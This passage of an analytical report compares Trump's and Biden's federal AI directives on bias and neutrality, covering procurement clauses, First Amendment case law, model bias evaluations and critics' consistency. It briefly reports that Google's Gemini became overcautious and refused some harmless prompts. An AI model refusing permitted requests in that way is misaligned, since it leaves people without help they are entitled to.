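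GSA's contract clause leaves out most of the partisan content of the order's requirement. It no longer names a contested view, and it caps what a vendor might have to pay, but officials still have wide discretion to decide what counts as ideological. GSA planned to extend the clause to its main schedule of contracts in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

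The Pentagon has left more of the wording to individual buyers. On October 20 its pricing and contracting office sent out templates for applying the principles, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Compliance is mandatory, but each branch can tailor the language to the purchase and its risks.

### Enforcement

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model violated the Unbiased AI Principles. But a company could have lost a sale over its model's perceived slant without any announcement, because OMB lets agencies use vendors' disclosures when they compare bids.

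Grok is the clearest test of whether officials apply the principles evenly. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned OMB that the model had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. If those examples are accurate, they are failures of truth-seeking under any reading of the order. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. xAI had signed its government contract in September 2025, before OMB's memo, so the weak rule on existing contracts may help explain the lack of action, but it doesn't explain the expanded use.

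The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is weaker evidence about the order because it does not show how officials would enforce a neutrality clause. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026), an opinion piece, connects the two, arguing that the administration's case rested on the claim that political bias harms the performance of models like Anthropic's Claude. But Fortune (2026) traced the standoff to months of negotiations over how the military could use the company's AI, which is a different question from whether its answers lean left. In August, a federal district judge found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply-chain risk, as FedScoop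 also reported.

### Beyond purchasing

Both presidents' policies also had effects outside federal contracts. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that many companies use to find and reduce problems in their AI systems. The framework's explicit references to diversity and inclusion mostly concern the people who manage AI risks. It covers harmful bias in the systems separately, so NIST could delete those references without deleting the guidance on bias. The Energy Department's 2026 instructions still direct contractors to the framework.

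The most far-reaching result of Biden's directives may be Colorado's 2024 AI act, which R Street traces to the Blueprint. The act requires developers and users of high-risk systems, such as those used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Biden had only recommended that private companies do this. But Colorado's legislators chose to enact the law, and they defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, a narrower standard than the Blueprint's "unjustified".

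Trump attacked the law before it took effect. In an executive order on state AI laws, signed the same day as OMB's memo, he wrote that Colorado's ban might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC's proposal on chatbots with "ideological objectives" followed in July 2026. His objection would have some merit if a lender raised one group's credit scores simply to equalize approvals, but much less if the lender dropped a postal code that predicts race better than it predicts repayment.

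The federal government was now opposing rules on private companies' decisions about people while considering rules on what their chatbots say.

### Google's Gemini images

Trump and his allies often cite Gemini as proof that progressive policy distorts AI. In February 2024, users who asked Google's model for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

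The Federalist blames the Biden administration. It describes a Google paper from early 2024 without giving the title. By the magazine's account, the paper documents the tuning and refers to Biden's order as "outlining" the standards behind the company's Responsible AI team. Even if that description is right, the citation would show only that Google knew about the order and wanted to appear in line with it, not that Google tuned the model because of it.

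The timing makes it less likely that the directives directly caused models to change. Google had already promised to avoid "unfair bias" in its 2018 AI principles. In July 2022, almost three months before the Blueprint, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL·E 2 would show more diverse people when a prompt did not specify race or sex. Developers were responding to a known defect, since image models tended to draw a chief executive as a white man unless told otherwise. EO 14110, which Biden signed less than four months before the Gemini episode, contained no instructions to companies on how to depict people.

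Informal influence is harder to rule out. Google had signed the July 2023 commitments, and a company that expects regulation has reason to show that it is reducing bias. But another company had adopted the same practice before the Blueprint, which suggests that Google would probably have tried something similar without Biden. The absurd results came from applying the practice to historical scenes.

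### Political slant before and after Trump's order

Trump was objecting to a real pattern. In a study published in May 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans rate answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw the slant, though Democrats saw less of it. Respondents found the answers less slanted when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. The study measured readers' perceptions, so it can't establish whether answers that seemed left-leaning were also inaccurate.

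Companies were already changing their models before Trump signed his order in July 2025. In February OpenAI revised its public rules for model behavior to say that its assistant should not have an agenda of its own. In April Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove bias from its new Llama 4.

OpenAI published its own evaluation that October. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and graded the replies for signs of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than conservative ones did. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 15 days after Trump signed the order, and training a model of that size takes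 months, so the order can hardly have caused most of the improvement.

Anthropic followed in November with a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts. A pair might consist of one request to defend the Democrats' health policy and another to defend the Republicans', and Anthropic used a grading model to check whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, when Biden was still president.

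These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in looking neutral, and the two tests measure different things. A model can treat both parties' requests equally and still slant its answer to a question that mentions neither party. Grok's high score on Anthropic's test also does not rule out the false claims that Hickok's coalition reported, because an even-handed model can still be inaccurate.

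The order may have had more effect on what companies measure and publish. Developers who want federal customers now have a reason to produce bias scores. In December 2025, OMB listed tests with "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of what agencies could request. Anthropic had published such a test a month earlier, so the government may have borrowed the idea from the industry.

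Dates alone can't distinguish the order's effect from the rest of Trump's influence. From his election in November 2024 onward, companies could see what he wanted, so changes made before the order may still have been responses to him. They may also have been responses to users of all parties who disliked being lectured. A better test would be to ask the same questions of models released before and after July 2025, and compare developers that sell to the US government with those that don't. If only the first group moved toward neutrality, or past it to the right, the order would be a much more likely cause.

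## What critics of each directive argue, and whether they are consistent

Whether Trump's order changes the models the public uses matters legally as well as politically. Under the First Amendment, a president has wide freedom to decide what the government buys, but much less to use government money or threats to change what everyone else can read.

### What the government may buy and whom it may pressure

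In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid doctors in federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The clinics could still give that advice in separate programs with other money. But in *AID v. AOSI* (2013), the Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what the groups said even in work the government hadn't paid for. So an agency can probably refuse to buy a socialist chatbot, but it would have a much weaker legal case for boycotting a developer because it sold one to somebody else.

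Vague rules are also easier to defend when the government is spending money. In *NEA v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "decency" and respect for diverse beliefs when awarding grants, though it accepted that an equally vague criminal law might have been struck down.

Officials can pressure private companies informally, a practice known as jawboning, without having a contract with them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's top financial regulator had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a speaker but may not coerce others into punishing the speaker for them.

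*Murthy v. Missouri*, from the same year, concerned Biden officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court ruled against the plaintiffs because they could not adequately link the restrictions on their own posts to the officials, or show that the harm was likely to recur. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started before much of the pressure. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had gone too far.

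Those two cases involved informal pressure. Balkinization (2025), a law blog, argues that the same principles should apply to executive orders that threaten private speech, even if the threat turns out to be empty. A federal appeals court seemed to disagree in March 2025, when it let Trump enforce parts of his orders against DEI programs while a lawsuit continued.

These arguments assume that a chatbot's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, but quotes one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not convinced that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. If they are not, the First Amendment would do little to stop either party from dictating what models output.

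### Is Trump's order constitutional?

Rozenshtein thinks Trump's order is permissible. In a podcast discussion, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025), *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, he argued that the government may have its own viewpoint and choose the tools it finds most useful. The order applies only to the models that agencies buy, so a company could still sell "WokeGPT" to everyone else. He also saw no problem with the disclosure rule, since a buyer needs to know what it is getting and the text of a system prompt is factual.

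On the day Trump signed the order, Markey called it "patently unconstitutional" in letters to Google's parent company and other leading developers, though he acknowledged that the details were unclear. He argued that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars will avoid chatbot answers that might upset the administration. But under *Rust*, a company's desire for a contract isn't enough to make the order unconstitutional. Markey would have to show that the order affects speech the government isn't buying.

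Two advocacy groups try to supply that step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, concedes that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. But it objects to using that power to influence what the public can get, because features companies add for a big customer often end up in everyone's product. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) gives the example of a college student who asks ChatGPT about climate change. The student will probably get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, because the same model serves both.

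Rozenshtein doubted that this would happen on a large scale. He argued that a base model learns from so much text that a developer can't easily steer it toward a narrow political result, but can easily give each customer a different system prompt. He accepted that large spillover effects would strengthen a First Amendment claim. So far nobody has shown that the order changed a model sold to the public. But Rufo, who helped officials define "woke AI", wrote in City Journal that Trump had already "shifted the direction of artificial intelligence away from woke". A company that sued could quote him as evidence that spillover was the aim, though judges would probably give more weight to the order's text.

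Chilson replies to these critics that the order only requires disclosure. "It doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda," he told the Associated Press. He is right about the neutrality principle, but under the Federal Register text, disclosure doesn't satisfy the truth-seeking principle, so an agency could still reject a fully disclosed model as untruthful. Chilson also said that nothing in the order tells companies what output to produce, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that models answer truthfully. He made these comments in July 2025, long before the Energy Department wrote a contract clause with no exception for disclosed slant.

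The Brennan Center admits that the order gives vendors "wiggle room". It worries more that a chatbot's answer could offend the administration and go viral, and that officials could then threaten the developer's contracts. Such a threat would be much closer to *Vullo* than to *Rust*. The Supreme Court also held in 1996, in the case of a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials, that the First Amendment protects contractors against retaliation. But a retaliation case over a chatbot's answer would be hard to get to court. Rozenshtein expected that no big AI company would sue a customer it hoped to keep. Anthropic did sue the government, but in a different dispute and after the Pentagon had already cut it off.

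Rozenshtein has the better argument about the order as written. Markey's argument would be much stronger against an official who used the order to threaten a company over its public chatbot.

### Would the same reasoning condemn Biden's directives?

The spillover argument also applies to Biden's directives. If a vendor changes its résumé-ranking software to satisfy an agency's equity rules, private employers who buy the software get the changes too. Many supporters of Biden's policy wanted that. EFF itself asks for strong safeguards to keep agencies from buying biased tools, and calls the Biden-era safeguards "already-feeble".

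The cases differ in what spills over. Hiring someone is not protected speech just because software ranks the applicants, but an answer about climate change is speech, at least in TechFreedom's view. The constitutional objection to Trump's order therefore applies mainly to one part of Biden's, the recommendations on "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs. If Biden's officials had made those words conditions of sale, EFF and the Brennan Center would have had the same reason to object, but the officials only encouraged agencies to ask vendors for test results.

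Conservatives make a jawboning argument against Biden as well. In *Trump's AI vision*, a late 2024 column in The Blaze, Brian Chau points out that OpenAI and Anthropic let the government's AI Safety Institute examine their models and that the institute did not disclose what changes it had recommended. He compares this with the contacts between officials and platforms in *Murthy*. He does not identify a threat, which *Vullo* would require, or any change a company made because of the institute.

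His evidence of influence is the Google paper that The Federalist also cites. He dates it to early 2023, months before Biden signed the order that Google was supposedly following, while The Federalist dates it to early 2024. He also blames bias tests such as WinoBias, which academics published in 2018 to check whether software assumes that a doctor is a man and a nurse is a woman. His best proposal is that agencies should publish all the feedback they give AI developers, which would expose improper pressure from either party. FIRE has proposed a similar disclosure law for officials' contacts with social media companies.

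### The critics of both presidents

The free speech group FIRE is hard to place, partly because it does not seem to have published a verdict on EO 14110. Three months after the order was issued, FIRE's Lukianoff warned Congress about controls on speech in the name of "safety" or "alignment", but he did not mention the order. He did object to federal funding for AI tools that target speech such as microaggressions. He also shared some of Trump's later diagnosis, saying that the biases of the expert class are often "baked into existing AI", and proposed more competition between models as the remedy. That July, Lukianoff and Goldstein (2024) again argued that giving officials too much power over speech is more dangerous than the costs of free expression.

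On Trump's order, an R Street Institute article quotes Lukianoff as saying that having the government decide what such principles mean in practice "is where things always get hairy". He is warning about how officials will apply the order and does not go as far as calling it unconstitutional. His warning fits the standard in FIRE's *Early flurry of executive orders a mixed bag for free speech*, an analysis of Trump's first orders in 2025. FIRE wrote that the government may control its own speech and stop paying for DEI programs, but may not deny people grants because of views they themselves express. FIRE has used the same principle under both presidents, but it has not condemned both AI orders.

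R Street criticized both directives. Its response to EO 14110 was titled *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. Adam Thierer of R Street then took up Lukianoff's warning in *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, adding that people who favor "alignment" disagree about which values it should promote. In July 2025 he and his colleague Purnell wrote that Trump's order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, because it doesn't regulate how companies build models, but that it could set a "dangerous precedent".

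In *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* (R Street Institute, spring 2026), Thierer and Purnell apply the same rule to Trump's order and Colorado's AI act, that government should not choose a model's viewpoints, whichever side wants it to. They consider Colorado's act worse because the state is regulating developers, while the federal government is only a buyer under Trump's order. They welcomed one use of federal money as leverage, a plan to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. That is consistent with their rule because the plan aims to give developers more freedom, but it means they can't object to all use of federal money as leverage.

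Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, another free-market think tank, called ideological neutrality in AI "really just unworkable" and predicted that developers would keep changing their models' output to suit whoever is in power. According to The American Bazaar, he was among those who agreed that Biden had gone too far in promoting DEI.

These critics would mostly let developers choose their models' values and let customers choose between models. That works for a person picking a chatbot, but it gives little guidance to an agency, which needs some criteria for deciding which model to buy. It also does little for a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening program, because the landlord is the customer and the tenant can't switch to a competing program.

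### "Anti-discrimination is the law"

In a Brookings commentary, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calls Trump's order "coerced ideological compliance". The best argument on his side against equating the two presidents' directives is that Biden was enforcing bans on discrimination that Congress had already passed, whereas no statute requires chatbots to avoid "ideological dogmas".

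Thierer gave a good reply in *A tech policy bonanza! The FCC, FTC, AI regulations, and more*, a FIRE podcast from early 2025. He said civil rights laws already cover discrimination by algorithms, and questioned what new rules add. Wheeler's side can answer that officials have to enforce those laws, and that those who have never examined screening software need guidance on applying an old statute to it. That answer doesn't justify the parts of Biden's directives that went beyond the statutes, which supporters have to defend as policy.

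Wheeler's complaint about vagueness is also limited to Trump's terms, though "equitable" leaves officials a lot of room too. He points to Missouri's attorney general, who accused four companies of bias because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general wasn't enforcing Trump's order, but the episode shows how easily an official can treat an unwelcome opinion as a factual error.

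### "Neutrality is not an ideology"

The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Accelerates Leftist Domination Of New Technology* (2023) predicts that the government will "strong-arm" companies into building critical race theory into their models. The passage it cites directs the Justice Department's civil rights division to prevent and address discrimination by automated systems, and does not mention critical race theory. The article is more persuasive when it quotes Jon Schweppe, of the conservative American Principles Project, who asks whether bureaucrats with their own political agenda should have such power over AI. A contracting officer deciding whether a chatbot is "ideological" under Trump's order would also have that power.

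Rufo mainly defends Trump's order rather than criticizing Biden's AI directives. His City Journal article does not discuss EO 14110, and his main target is the AI companies. His side's best argument that the two presidents' directives are not equally politicizing is that neutrality favors no side. The public expects civil servants to serve Republicans and Democrats alike, and it can reasonably expect the same of the software civil servants use.

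Rozenshtein defends a modest version of this. He says strict neutrality is impossible because every model has some worldview, but the order can sensibly require a tolerant, open-minded model. Tolerance and open-mindedness are themselves liberal values, though a liberal democracy may reasonably prefer them in its own tools.

The strongest reply is that Trump's examples are all left-leaning. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in a story republished by Jewish World Review that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Axios reported that David Sacks, the adviser who helped design the order, said of the biases it was meant to stop that "really DEI is the main one". Few people would consider a rule against partisan civil servants neutral if it listed only Democratic opinions. OMB and the General Services Administration later dropped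 the reference to DEI, so Rufo's defense fits their wording better than Trump's.

Truth and neutrality can also conflict. Renée DiResta, a researcher on online manipulation, pointed out on the podcast that many Americans on the right wrongly believe that vaccines cause autism, so an accurate answer may look biased to them. A harder case comes from EFF, which reports that more than 90% of judges in images from the generator Stable Diffusion were men, although women make up 34% of real judges. Trump's order covers language models, but the same problem could arise when a chatbot writes stories about judges. Correcting the proportion would make the output more accurate, yet Trump listed "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as a form of DEI.

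### Chilson, Markey and the consistency check

Chilson's judgments of the two orders are consistent. He told Congress in March 2024 that Biden's AI order was an overreach, and 16 months later he called Trump's "pretty light touch". In 2024 he objected to Biden's regulating private companies without Congress, not to equity. He accepted the rules for the government's own use of AI, and his example was a section on criminal justice from the order's civil rights provisions. Trump's order is about what the government buys for itself, so his objection to Biden's order doesn't apply to it.

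The standard fits less well with what Chilson said about indirect pressure. In 2024 he warned that companies could not safely ignore even nonbinding guidance, and that a president's "encouragement" of a regulator usually gets results. When Trump encourages companies to drop "woke" AI, that deserves the same suspicion. The FTC's 2026 proposal on chatbots with "ideological objectives" would test Chilson's consistency better than the order does, because it would apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

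Markey has the opposite record. In October 2023 he and other Democrats urged Biden to make the Blueprint binding whenever an agency buys AI that could affect people's rights, and to extend the requirements to "any entity taking federal dollars". They wrote that this would send "a clear message" to private companies and help advance racial equity (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). When Biden signed the order, Markey and Jayapal applauded new safeguards on how the government "regulates, uses, and obtains" AI (Jayapal and Markey, 2023). Less than two years later, Markey objected to Trump's use of purchasing power.

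In 2025, though, Markey objected specifically to purchasing that pushes companies toward "certain political viewpoints". The 2023 letter covered facial recognition, credit scores, benefits and hiring, and in it he requested impact assessments, not particular answers from chatbots. He can consistently hold that the government may use contracts to protect people from unfair decisions but not to steer political speech. But because he had asked Biden to apply the same kind of financial pressure, he can't consistently argue that such pressure alone makes Trump's order improper. A conservative who regards "racial equity" as a political viewpoint will also not accept his distinction between preventing unfair decisions and steering political speech.

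| Critic | On Biden's directives | On Trump's order | Does one standard explain both verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilson | Opposed duties on private firms without Congress; accepted rules for the government's own AI | "Pretty light touch" | Mostly, but he took indirect pressure more seriously under Biden |
| Markey | Asked for the Blueprint to govern federal purchases; applauded the order | Unconstitutional pressure to adopt political viewpoints | Mostly, if equity rules for decisions are not a political viewpoint |
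| Wheeler, at Brookings | Accountability for unlawful discrimination | "Coerced ideological compliance" through undefined terms | Partly: his objection to vagueness also applies to "equity" |
| EFF | Safeguards too feeble | Censorship through contracts | Yes, if rules on decisions differ from rules on speech |
| R Street Institute | A "regulatory cage"; the Blueprint inspired harmful state bills | Probably constitutional, but a dangerous precedent | Yes: government should not shape developers' choices, and regulating is worse than buying |
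| Hauser, in The American Bazaar | Went too far on DEI, by the outlet's account | Neutrality is "unworkable" | Yes: he distrusts political requirements from either party |
| Lukianoff, of FIRE | General warning about "safety" and "alignment"; no known verdict on EO 14110 | Official definitions of neutrality get "hairy" | The same principle, but not two comparable verdicts |
| The Blaze | Censorship of conservative views | A later column says Trump is right to resist "ideological manipulation" | Only if removing equity goals leaves a neutral model |
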